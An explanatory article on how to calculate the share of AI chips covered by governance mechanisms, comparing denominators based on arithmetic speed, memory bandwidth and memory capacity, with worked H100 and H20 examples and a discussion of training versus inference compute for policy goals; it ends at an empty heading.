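# Measuring governance coverage of AI chips against training compute and inference compute

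## What a coverage share is and how the choice of denominator changes it

AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors for the very large amounts of parallel arithmetic that machine-learning models need. The main families are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Developers use thousands of them at once to build a model, and thousands more to run it for users. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025 (*What you need to know about AI chips*, 2026). TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan.

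Several governments and researchers want to use AI chips to control AI, because chips are physical objects that few firms can make and are therefore easier to track than software. A governance mechanism is a feature of a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that operates the chip) that lets an authority verify, report or limit the chip's use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposals by whether they monitor, verify or enforce. A counter that records how many operations a chip has performed is a monitoring mechanism, and a licence check that halts the chip once its allowance runs out is an enforcement mechanism. Some of the proposals, such as cloud billing records, customer identity checks and electricity metering, do not change the chip, so they do not count towards coverage.

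A governed chip is one with a working governance mechanism. The coverage share is the fraction of the world's AI computing capacity that governed chips provide. A legislator or treaty negotiator can use it to judge how much capacity a scheme would reach and how much would remain for a developer who wanted to avoid the scheme. But "capacity" is ambiguous, because a chip has several kinds of capacity and may have a lot of one and little of another.

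### What the specifications measure

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a language model. It uses an enormous body of text to adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Both need arithmetic and memory, but in different proportions.

Peak FLOP/s is the largest number of arithmetic operations a chip can perform in a second. (A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single multiplication or addition, and a TFLOP/s is a trillion of them per second.) The figure is meaningful only when the number format is given. As a rough rule, according to Epoch AI, halving the precision of the arithmetic doubles a chip's throughput, so a chip's peak is about twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit numbers.

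Memory capacity is the amount of data, in gigabytes, that a chip's attached memory can hold, which includes the model's parameters and its working state. Memory bandwidth is the rate, in terabytes per second, at which the chip can move that data to its arithmetic units. Most data-centre AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory beside the processor. Epoch AI tracks the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips because bandwidth often limits inference before arithmetic does.

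The usual unit for adding up chips of different kinds is the H100-equivalent, based on the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For chips that do not support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* substitutes the 16-bit speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents when the database launched.

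H100-equivalents don't account for memory. Epoch AI calls operations per second the single most useful metric, but also "an imperfect proxy based on specifications on paper". Anyone who expresses coverage in H100-equivalents is measuring it by arithmetic speed, whether or not they meant to.

### The formula

For a stock made up of several chip types, the coverage share is:

**coverage share = Σ (nᵢ × wᵢ × gᵢ) ÷ Σ (nᵢ × wᵢ)**

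Here nᵢ is the number of chips of type i, wᵢ is the weight given to each chip of that type, and gᵢ is the governed fraction, the proportion of those chips on which the mechanism is present and working. Σ means the sum over all chip types. The denominator is the total capacity, and the numerator is the part of that capacity on governed chips.

The first of the three inputs, the number of chips, must be estimated because most designers do not publish exact sales. Epoch AI's 90% intervals mostly span a factor of about two. The second, the governed fraction, is a factual question once someone has defined what counts as a working mechanism. The third, the weight, depends on what the person calculating the share wants to know, so better data cannot settle it. Most of the disagreement over denominators is about the weight.

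If the weight is 1 for every chip, the formula counts units. If the weight is peak FLOP/s, the formula measures coverage of arithmetic speed, which suits questions about large pretraining runs. If it is bandwidth or memory capacity, the formula comes closer to measuring coverage of the ability to serve models to users. Coverage of the same stock of chips can differ considerably depending on the weight. According to Epoch AI's figures, by late 2025 Nvidia accounted for about half of the AI chips sold and over 66% of computing capacity. If every Nvidia chip and no other chip had carried a governance mechanism, coverage would have been about 50% by unit count and about two thirds by arithmetic speed.

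The formula gives the same share under different denominators in two cases. First, multiplying every weight by the same constant leaves the share unchanged, so raw FLOP/s and H100-equivalents give the same result if they rest on the same number format. Second, if every chip type has the same governed fraction, the coverage share equals that fraction under any weight. For example, a mechanism on exactly half of each type covers 50% of the arithmetic, bandwidth and memory. Two denominators can disagree only if the governed fraction differs between chip types and those types differ in their ratio of arithmetic to memory. Both conditions are easy to meet in practice. Designers add features to new generations first, and export laws apply only to some destinations and some models.

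### Two million chips, two answers

Suppose there were only two kinds of chip in the world, with one million H100s, all governed, and one million H20s, none governed. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market under US export rules. It does arithmetic much more slowly than the H100 but has slightly more memory.

Nvidia's product page lists the H100 SXM, the version for dense servers, at 1,979 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, with 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 80 GB of memory. The TFLOP/s figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips part of the arithmetic because a fixed proportion of the model's parameters are zero. Nvidia notes in the H100 datasheet that speeds are half as high without sparsity, so the figure to use is about 989 TFLOP/s dense. The commonly quoted figures for the H20 are about 148 TFLOP/s dense at 16 bits, 4.0 TB/s and 96 GB, but anyone reusing them in a published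 share should first confirm them against Nvidia's datasheet.

| Weight | One H100 | One H20 | Calculation | Coverage share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit count | 1 | 1 | 1 ÷ 2 | 50% |
| Peak dense 16-bit speed | 989 TFLOP/s | 148 TFLOP/s | 989 ÷ 1,137 | 87.0% |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 ÷ 7.35 | 45.6% |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 96 GB | 80 ÷ 176 | 45.5% |

Coverage is 87% by arithmetic speed and a little under 46% by either measure of memory. The chips, their owners and the mechanism are the same in every row. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, so a million H20s add only about 150,000 H100-equivalents to the denominator. Measured by memory, they add about 1.2 million.

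For a large pretraining run, a reader could fairly conclude from the 87% that the ungoverned remainder is too small to worry about, though a million H20s is still a great deal of hardware (about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second at peak). The same conclusion would be poorly supported for serving models to users, because the ungoverned H20s have more than half of the memory bandwidth in the example. If the H20s carried the mechanism and the H100s did not, coverage would be 13% by arithmetic speed and 54% by bandwidth.

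Real workloads rarely depend on one specification. If a job spends part of its time waiting for arithmetic and part waiting for memory, an H20 is worth between 0.15 and 1.2 H100s, and the coverage share is between 46% and 87%. Networking and software can shift the result further.

Small errors in the inputs also change the result. Someone who compared the H100's headline 1,979 TFLOP/s, which assumes sparsity, with the H20's dense 148 would report 93% coverage, six points too high, even though both figures are correct. The product name can also mislead, because Nvidia's datasheet lists a PCIe version of the H100 that plugs into an ordinary server slot. It has the same 80 GB of memory, but its bandwidth is only 2 TB/s and its 16-bit speed is 1,513 TFLOP/s with sparsity, or about 757 without. If the million governed H100s were PCIe cards, coverage would fall only to about 84% by arithmetic speed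 but to 33% by bandwidth.

### How far governance mechanisms are deployed today

The example assumes a million governed H100s. No deployment of that size is public. The closest is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that Nvidia introduced in 2025 and offers free to owners and operators of its data-centre GPUs. Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that the service reached over 100,000 GPUs. The company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, according to an Nvidia disclosure cited by Epoch AI. Against those 7 million, 100,000 is about 1.4%, and the present share is probably lower because Nvidia has shipped chips for another year since then. This share counts units, and weighting them by computing power would require a breakdown by GPU model.

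It is debatable whether even these chips are fully governed. Fleet Intelligence relies on a program that the operator installs on the server beside the GPU. According to Nvidia, the program sends readings on power, temperature, errors and use to a cloud service but cannot change the machine's configuration, so it can report on chips but not limit them. It can also carry out attestation, a cryptographic check that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. The GPU measures its own state and signs the measurements with a certificate held on the device, and a remote Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Attestation works on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation but not on Hopper, so an H100 can report through the service but cannot supply this proof.

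According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, enrolment was until recently voluntary except for cloud providers in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. In its November announcement, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the service, so that customers can verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US export-control agency.

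Google is harder to classify. Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that the company already tracks the location of its in-house AI chips and others across its data centres for security. If private tracking counted as governance, the numerator would include a large part of the output of Google, the second-largest chip designer. Private tracking should not count on its own, because a governance mechanism has to let an authority check something, and only Google can see the locations it tracks internally.

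Stronger mechanisms are further off. Ansari rates on-chip metering, in which tamper-resistant hardware counts operations, as still requiring research and development. The H100 already has performance counters that track operations and memory accesses, but its makers designed them for debugging, and anyone with access to the firmware interface can reach them. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a full implementation, which would then take four more years to become sufficiently widespread.

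The Chip Security Act, a US bill, could raise coverage sooner by directing the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism on advanced AI chips sent abroad. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The version that a House committee passed in March gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

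Compliance with the Act would not always produce a governed chip. An earlier text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would allow location checks by ping, in which a trusted server at a known place times the chip's reply to estimate its distance. It would also allow periodic on-site audits, which use no feature of the chip. The Act would not apply to chips inside the United States, where 72% of the AI compute shipped since 2022 has ended up, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A mechanism on every exported chip would therefore cover at most 28% of the world's computing power, and less in practice, because about 10% is in China and includes chips that China makes itself. Coverage shares of 50% or 90% therefore describe future proposals, and anyone who publishes a figure that large should state the rule or agreement it assumes.

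## How pretraining, inference and reinforcement learning use a chip

An H20 is equivalent to between 0.15 and 1.2 H100s, depending on the job's arithmetic intensity, the number of arithmetic operations it performs for each byte it moves from memory. Fast arithmetic benefits jobs with high intensity, such as one that uses each number it fetches a thousand times, while fast memory benefits jobs with low intensity, such as one that uses each number only once.

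### The roofline model

Engineers use the roofline model to estimate the highest speed at which a chip can run a given job. A chip can calculate and fetch data at the same time, so whichever takes longer sets the pace:

**attainable speed = the lesser of peak FLOP/s and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)**

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a graph of speed against intensity in which a line rises with a slope set by bandwidth until it reaches a flat ceiling set by peak FLOP/s. The line meets the ceiling at the crossover point, or ridge point, where intensity equals peak FLOP/s divided by bandwidth. Jobs below that intensity are memory-bound, so faster arithmetic would not speed them up, while jobs above it are compute-bound and would not benefit from faster memory.

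For 16-bit work, an H100 can perform 989.5 trillion operations per second and move 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so its crossover is about 295 operations per byte. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) has the same calculation. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists 148 trillion operations and 4.0 trillion bytes per second for the H20, which gives a crossover of 37 operations per byte.

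| Operations per byte | H100 (TFLOP/s) | H20 (TFLOP/s) | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.35 | 4.0 | 1.19 |
| 37 | 124 | 148 | 1.19 |
| 44 | 148 | 148 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 335 | 148 | 0.44 |
| 295 or more | 989 | 148 | 0.15 |

The H100 matches the H20's speed at about 44 operations per byte, long before it reaches its own peak computing speed. Its lead then grows steadily until it is 6.7 times as fast. The H20 is therefore the better chip only for jobs that are strongly memory-bound.

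### Where pretraining, prefill and decode fall

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining the text already exists, so the chip can work on thousands of tokens at once. In the forward pass of each training step, the model predicts the next token at every position. The backward pass then calculates how each of the model's parameters, or weights, contributed to the errors, and an optimiser adjusts the weights. The forward pass takes about two operations per weight per token (a multiplication and an addition), and the backward pass takes about four.

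A weight stored at 16 bits occupies two bytes. If the chip reads it once and applies it to T tokens, the forward pass performs 2T operations for those two bytes, an intensity of T operations per byte. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training an open model on long documents, with each chip handling about 8,000 tokens of each training example. That is roughly 8,000 operations per byte, 27 times the H100's crossover and over 200 times the H20's. Some parts of a training step, such as the optimiser's update, have much lower intensity, so no real run reaches peak speed throughout. But most of the work is compute-bound on both chips.

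Inference has two phases. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass, similar to the forward pass of training. For a prompt of ordinary length at 16 bits, Singh puts prefill's intensity at about one operation per byte for each prompt token. A 2,000-token prompt is therefore far above both crossovers, and 300 tokens are enough to reach the H100's crossover.

During prefill, the chip also stores intermediate results called keys and values for every token. The model's attention mechanism uses them to relate each new token to all the earlier ones. The stored results are called the KV cache. Without it, the chip would have to recalculate the keys and values of all the earlier tokens each time it generated a new one.

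In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip cannot compute them in parallel. When serving a single user, the chip reads every weight for each token and performs two operations with each weight. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, that is one operation per byte, compared with 295 at the H100's crossover.

### One user and a 70-billion-parameter model

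Take a dense model, one in which every parameter takes part in producing every token, with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each. The weights occupy 70 GB. The chip must read all of them for each output token, so bandwidth sets the maximum speed for one user:

- H100: 3,350 GB/s ÷ 70 GB ≈ 48 tokens per second
- H20: 4,000 GB/s ÷ 70 GB ≈ 57 tokens per second

*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) adds the KV cache to the bytes the chip reads and uses the same calculation to get a lower bound on the time per token. Real systems are slower than this bound.

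Prefill reverses the ranking. Each prompt token takes about 140 billion operations, so a 10,000-token prompt takes 1.4 × 10¹⁵. At peak 16-bit speed, that is 1.4 seconds on an H100 and 9.5 seconds on an H20, about 6.7 times as long. (This leaves out the arithmetic of attention, which grows with the length of the prompt.)

Which chip finishes a request sooner depends on the ratio of input to output. With 1,000 tokens of each, the H20 needs at least 18 seconds and the H100 at least 21. With 10,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, the H100 needs 12 seconds and the H20 needs 18. The two chips take equal time when the input is about 4.2 times as long as the output.

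AI agents, which work through a task over many turns, tend to have much longer inputs than outputs. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replayed coding-agent sessions in which the median request to one model had about 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. Most of that input repeats earlier turns, so the serving system can reuse the KV cache instead of running prefill again. Even if the cache covers 95% of the input, about 4,400 tokens still need prefill, more than ten for each output token. Inference therefore does not always favour the chip with more bandwidth.

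The weights in the example also take up most of the chip's memory. They leave 10 GB for the KV cache and everything else on an 80 GB H100, and 26 GB on a 96 GB H20. Operators normally leave some memory free. In a test reported in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the serving software could use 85% of an H100's memory for weights and cache. That is 68 GB, so the 70-billion-parameter model, with its 70 GB of weights, would not fit at this setting.

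### How batching changes decode

Serving one user at a time leaves nearly all of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused, so operators decode for many users in a batch. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares batching to one trip to a warehouse that fills many orders. The chip fetches each weight once per step and applies it to the next token of every user in the batch, so the arithmetic grows with the number of users while the weight traffic stays the same.

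Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, derives the batch size at which reading the weights and doing the arithmetic take equally long:

**b\* = p × C ÷ (2 × B)**

p is the number of bytes per weight, C the chip's FLOP/s and B its bandwidth. With 16-bit weights, b\* equals the crossover point, which is 295 users on an H100 and 37 on an H20. Storing the weights at 8 bits while calculating at 16 halves both figures, to about 148 and 18. Beyond b\*, extra users slow the service for everyone without lowering the cost per token.

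If the KV cache took up no memory or bandwidth, the H20's combined output in the 70-billion-parameter example would stop rising at 18 users, at about 1,060 tokens per second. The H100 would overtake it at around 22 users and reach about 7,070 tokens per second at 148 users. Batching can therefore turn a one-fifth speed advantage for the H20 into a 6.7-fold advantage for the H100.

The KV cache often prevents this. Users can share the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache. According to Singh, attention in a typical current design performs only about 8 operations per byte of cache, however large the batch. That is below the crossover of both chips. The caches also have to fit in memory, and they often fill it before the batch reaches b\*.

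### How the KV cache limits the number of users

The size of the cache follows from the design of the model:

**bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number**

The formula multiplies by 2 because the model stores both a key and a value. Layers are the successive stages of the model, KV heads are the separate sets of keys and values that each layer keeps, and the head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains. Singh applies the formula to Llama-3-70B, a dense open model from 2024, which has 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128. At 16 bits per number, the model needs 327,680 bytes per token, or 42 GB for one conversation of 128,000 tokens. The 10 GB left on the H100 in the earlier example would hold about 30,000 tokens, or about 200 for each of the 148 users needed to reach the arithmetic limit.

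Newer models need less. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, has 64 layers, but only 16 of them keep a cache that grows with the conversation. With 4 KV heads and a head dimension of 256, *Minima-KV* (2026) calculates 65,536 bytes per token at 16 bits, or 8.6 GB for a conversation of 131,072 tokens. With 8-bit weights, the model takes up 27 GB and leaves 53 GB on an H100 and 69 GB on an H20:

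| Length of each conversation | Most users on one H100 | Most users on one H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 tokens | 24 | 32 |
| 131,072 tokens | 6 | 8 |

These are upper limits, because the software needs some working space and the other 48 layers keep a small fixed state for each user. Storing the cache at 8 bits instead of 16 would double these limits.

Six users are far too few to bring decode near the H100's arithmetic limit. The chip would read 27 GB of weights and about 52 GB of cache in each step, so its bandwidth would allow about 43 steps per second, or about 256 tokens per second across the six users. An H20 with eight users would produce about 334 tokens per second. In this case one H20 produces about 1.3 times as many tokens as one H100. That is slightly more than the ratio of their bandwidths, because the H20's extra memory lets it serve more users each time it reads the weights.

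Longer conversations quickly use up the space. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, the serving software reported room for 245,088 tokens when it ran Qwen3-14B on one H100. That is enough for 119 conversations of 2,048 tokens but only 7 of 32,768.

Developers have recently found ways to shrink the cache much further. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) presents a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek whose main cache takes 890 bytes per token, partly because it shares entries between layers and stores them at 4 bits. A conversation of one million tokens takes 0.89 GB, compared with 328 GB for Llama-3-70B. The model has 552 billion main parameters. Stored at 8 bits each, they would leave 88 GB free on a server with eight H100s, enough for the main caches of about 98 such conversations. A server with eight H20s would have 216 GB free, enough for about 242. These estimates leave out the model's smaller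 caches and another 196 billion parameters that work as a lookup memory. The H20 server has only 20% more memory but fits almost two and a half times as many conversations, because the weights take up the same space on both servers.

Quilici and colleagues saw a similar effect on Nvidia's newer chips. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200, and its cache for DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro model held about 43 million tokens, compared with 22 million on the B200. Operators can move idle caches to a server's ordinary memory, but on the older H200 this caused unreasonable delays as the number of users grew.

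The memory needed per token therefore now depends on the model as much as on the task. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) estimates that Kimi K3, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, needs about 24 GiB of cache at one million tokens, while a conventional design of the same depth would need about 2.5 TiB. The estimate uses assumed dimensions that Moonshot has not published. A weight for memory capacity derived from Llama-3-70B would not suit models like Kimi K3.

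### Mixture-of-experts models, low precision and links between chips

Most large open models are now mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only 49 billion per token. The amount of arithmetic per token depends on the active parameters, but all 1.6 trillion have to be held in memory. Even at 4 bits each, they would take up 800 GB, more than a server with eight H100s or eight H20s can hold.

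A mixture of experts also needs larger batches. Different tokens use different experts, so each expert processes only a small part of a batch. If the tokens spread evenly, each of V4 Pro's weights is applied to about 3% of them, and the batch must be about 33 times as large to reach the same intensity. On an H100 with 16-bit weights, that raises b\* from 295 to roughly 9,600. These models therefore depend more on memory during decode than dense models that do the same amount of arithmetic. Pretraining batches are usually large enough to give each expert plenty of tokens.

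Low-precision formats reduce the number of bytes a chip has to store and move. Going from 8 bits to 4 shrinks the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model to 35 GB and doubles the limit for one user, to about 96 tokens per second on an H100 and 114 on an H20. Arithmetic speeds up only if the chip has circuits for the format. DeepSeek stores V4's experts at 4 bits, but according to its report, current hardware multiplies 4-bit by 8-bit numbers no faster than two 8-bit numbers. Storing the experts at 4 bits therefore saves memory and bandwidth but doesn't speed up prefill. When a chip calculates at 8 bits instead of 16, its peak arithmetic speed roughly doubles, which raises its crossover to about 590 operations per byte for the H100 and 74 for the H20.

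Several linked chips can share one model. Each chip holds and reads only part of the weights, which speeds up reading, but the chips must combine their results several times in every layer. Erdil models the time per token as one chip's reading time divided by the number of chips, plus a communication delay that grows with the number of chips. With 80 layers, four exchanges per layer and Erdil's assumption of one microsecond per hop, the 70-billion-parameter model reaches its highest speed for a single user on about 16 H100s. It then produces around 310 tokens per second, 6.5 times the speed of one chip, and adding more chips makes it slower. Aggregate bandwidth therefore overstates how fast a group of chips can serve one user, though the chips can be split into separate groups to serve more users.

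### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning (RL) to improve a model's reasoning and its ability to act as an agent. The model learns from its own attempts at tasks, so it has to produce much of its training data itself. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe a loop with three stages:

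1. **Generating attempts.** The system selects a batch of tasks, such as maths problems, and the model writes several attempts at each. Researchers call this stage the rollout. An agent may also run code or use a website during an attempt.
2. **Scoring them.** A program checks the answers or runs the code, or another model judges the result.
3. **Updating the weights.** Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the unsuccessful ones less likely. The system then copies the new weights to the chips that generate attempts, and the loop starts again.

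In GRPO, a widely used method, the update depends on how each attempt at a task compares with the others. The system subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt gets the same score, the results are all zero, and the model learns nothing from the computing used on that task.

*Jet-RL* (2026) matches the stages of reinforcement learning to the workloads above, classing generation as decode, scoring by another model as prefill, and the update as training. A developer cannot generate all the attempts in advance, because after each update the next batch should come from the updated model.

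Several teams have measured how much of the loop's time goes to generation. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for three workloads at Moonshot AI, including one with its trillion-parameter model Kimi-K2. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) covers two smaller models, each trained first with short outputs and then with long reasoning. Gholipour and colleagues timed a run based on ordinary production requests and a variant with longer reasoning. Gao and colleagues timed an agent that fixes software.

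| Measurement | Workload | Share of time spent generating |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Kimi-K2 | 87% |
| Qin and colleagues | Moonlight | 84% |
| Qin and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-72B | 63% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | Long reasoning, 8 billion and 30 billion parameters | 81% and 87% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | Short outputs, same two sizes | 37% and 23% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Production requests, then longer reasoning | 49%, then 58% |
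| Gao and colleagues | Software agent | 54% |

Output length explains much of the spread in generation's share of the time. In the CantoneseLLM runs, that share more than doubled when the same models began to write long chains of reasoning. For the software agent, generation took a little over half of the loop's time, setting up the agent's environments took 15%, and weight updates took 23%.

The share of time chips spend on a task doesn't measure their share of useful work. In the systems that Qin and colleagues studied, the update has to wait until the last attempt is finished, and attempts ranged from a few hundred tokens to 96,000. Near the end, a few very long attempts kept going while most of the chips were still occupied but had little to do. This period could take up almost half of the generation time.

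Some developers avoid part of the waiting by giving generation its own chips. The Olmo 3 team used 20 servers of H100s to generate attempts for its 32-billion-parameter model and 8 to update it. The updating servers still sat idle 75% of the time. The team estimated that generation used about five times as much compute as the updates, and about 14 times as much for its 7-billion-parameter model. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) divided 512 H200s equally between generation and updates for a much larger model that operates computers. These figures cover only the RL stage, so they do not show how much of a model's total development compute goes to generation.

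Generation and training can use different kinds of chip when they run on separate chips. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared H20s with H800s, an earlier Nvidia chip for China with the H100's arithmetic and memory but slower links. At the paper's rental prices of $1.85 an hour for the H20 and $5.28 for the H800, the H20 was 2.72 times as cost-efficient for generation and the H800 3.12 times as cost-efficient for training. Adjusted for price, these ratios mean that one H20 did about 95% of an H800's work in generation and about 11% in training. The training figure is below the 15% that peak FLOP/s would suggest. *AReaL-Hex* attributes the shortfall to the difficulty of coordinating many slower chips, and reports that five H20s could not replace one H800. The paper calls five H20s theoretically equal to one H800, but by the published specifications it would take 6.7 H20s to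 match one.

Results from Gao and colleagues are less favourable to the H20. They compared six H20s with two H800s, which together cost about as much, while an 8-billion-parameter model generated attempts. On maths tasks, which need long answers and so a lot of decode, the H20s took 49% to 79% of the H800s' time, so each H20 did between 0.42 and 0.68 of an H800's work. On a visual game with many turns, where prefill dominates, the H800s took as little as 53% of the H20s' time. At that extreme, each H20 did only about 0.18 of an H800's work. Even within generation, an H20's output relative to an H800's varied almost fourfold with the task.

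The two kinds of chip can also be in different data centres. *StreamRL* (2025) moved generation to 32 H20s in a different data centre and kept training on H800s, which raised throughput per unit of hardware cost by 23% to 31%. Even for a 72-billion-parameter model, sending the new weights over a dedicated link took less than 10 seconds per round, under 2% of the total time. Chips that are poor at pretraining can therefore help to build a model as well as run it, which complicates any denominator that uses peak FLOP/s to measure capacity for building models.

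## Deciding which kind of compute the coverage figure should describe

The right denominator for a coverage share depends on what the governance mechanism is for. Anyone calculating that share should therefore first name the activity the mechanism must constrain, specifically enough that an inspector could tell whether it had happened.

The coverage figure's denominator should follow from a specific policy goal. If the goal is that no developer can carry out a pretraining run of more than 10²⁶ operations without the authority's knowledge, the denominator should be based on arithmetic speed. If the goal is that no organisation can run more than a million AI agents without the authority's knowledge, it should be based on serving capacity. "Controlling advanced AI" is too vague a goal to determine which denominator to use.

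The activity also affects the numerator. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses, among other mechanisms, a physical limit on the links between chips. This limit would make large pretraining runs harder, because they need thousands of chips that exchange data constantly. It would affect inference much less, because a small group of chips can serve a model. A chip with this limit is therefore governed for large training runs but largely ungoverned for inference. Location verification, by contrast, works the same way whatever the chip is running.

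### The case for measuring training compute

Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate the use of AI models, but argue that this would not be enough to prevent the most severe harms. One reason is that models are hard to contain. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, but running a copy may take only a few dozen. Once a model's weights have been published or stolen, an authority would struggle to find every copy.

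The other reason is that some harms do not depend on how widely people use a model. A model would only have to design a dangerous pathogen once, because people could then share the design. An authority that wants to prevent this has to act before the model exists, and a large training run is relatively easy to notice. Sastry and colleagues counted only tens of organisations working at the frontier in 2024, and those organisations used supercomputers that could draw dozens of megawatts.

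Existing rules measure training by the number of operations it uses. The EU AI Act places extra duties on models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, also used 10²⁶. It also required companies to report any computing cluster that was in one data centre, had fast enough network links and was capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second.

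Completing a run of 10²⁶ operations in six months would take about 21,000 H100s or 143,000 H20s, assuming the chips reach 30% of their peak 16-bit speed. Either is a large, expensive cluster, but 21,000 H100s are only about 0.1% of the 20 million or so H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. So even if governance covers a high share of chips, measured by arithmetic speed, the ungoverned chips could be enough for many such runs, provided that one developer can gather and connect them.

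The case also depends on training compute being a good guide to what a model can do. Sastry and colleagues call compute one of the most reliable indicators of a system's potential impact, because models have consistently become more capable as developers spent more on training. But they also call training compute only a high-level proxy, and warn that cheap improvements after training could drastically change a model's abilities.

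### The case for measuring inference compute

In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its score on a difficult maths test rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute used for each answer. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) describes this as a new scaling law, under which performance improves with compute during deployment as well as during training.

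*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord 2025) explains why this is a problem for rules based on training compute. Work at Epoch AI suggests that using ten times as much inference compute on a task can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pretraining compute. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, far below the American thresholds, that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ when it uses 10,000 times as much inference compute.

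That example depends heavily on the exchange rate between inference and pretraining compute. Four tenfold increases in inference would be worth between 81 and 10,000 times as much pretraining. Ord's factor of 1,000 is within that range, but at the low end the model would perform like one trained with about 8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is short of 10²⁶. The gains also often level off after inference has grown by a few orders of magnitude. But developers have been raising that limit. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

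Inference compute also limits how much work a model can do in total. Ord points out that if each task needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. In the earlier example of a 27-billion-parameter model, one H20 had room for at most eight conversations of about 131,000 tokens, so a million H20s could serve up to 8 million agents with contexts of that length. If each task took 100 times as much inference, the same chips would do the work of only 80,000 agents.

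If inference makes up most of the cost, access to chips matters more relative to access to the model. A thief who steals the weights still has to pay for inference, so theft saves less money. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* applies the same reasoning to states. Even if one country stole another's best model, the country with more chips and electricity for inference might still get more out of it.

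Total inference compute can also overtake training compute, a point Caparelli Piochi makes about AI agents in *The Inference Gap*. Pretraining takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, so inference overtakes it once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 45 trillion. A million agents that each processed a million tokens a day would reach that point in 45 days, or later if they reused much of their input from a cache.

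Inference coverage is less informative about small-scale misuse. If a few dozen chips are enough to run a dangerous model, even 99% coverage would leave far more chips ungoverned than a malicious user needs. According to Ord, inference scaling could make some of this misuse easier, because someone who needs only a few answers can use a lot of compute on each one and make do with a weaker model. Operators can also spread inference over many sites, which makes it harder to monitor than a large training run.

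The choice between training compute and inference compute as the denominator depends largely on how the harm grows. If it grows with the number of agents or the volume of output, as with mass surveillance or large influence operations, inference-relevant compute is the better measure. If a single answer could do the damage, coverage of inference compute offers little reassurance, and the authority has to act during training or use controls that do not depend on chips.

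Ord does not conclude that regulators should abandon training thresholds. Models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from extra inference, and the most capable models will probably still be those that use a lot of compute. This supports keeping the training measure and adding an inference measure.

### How developers divide their compute

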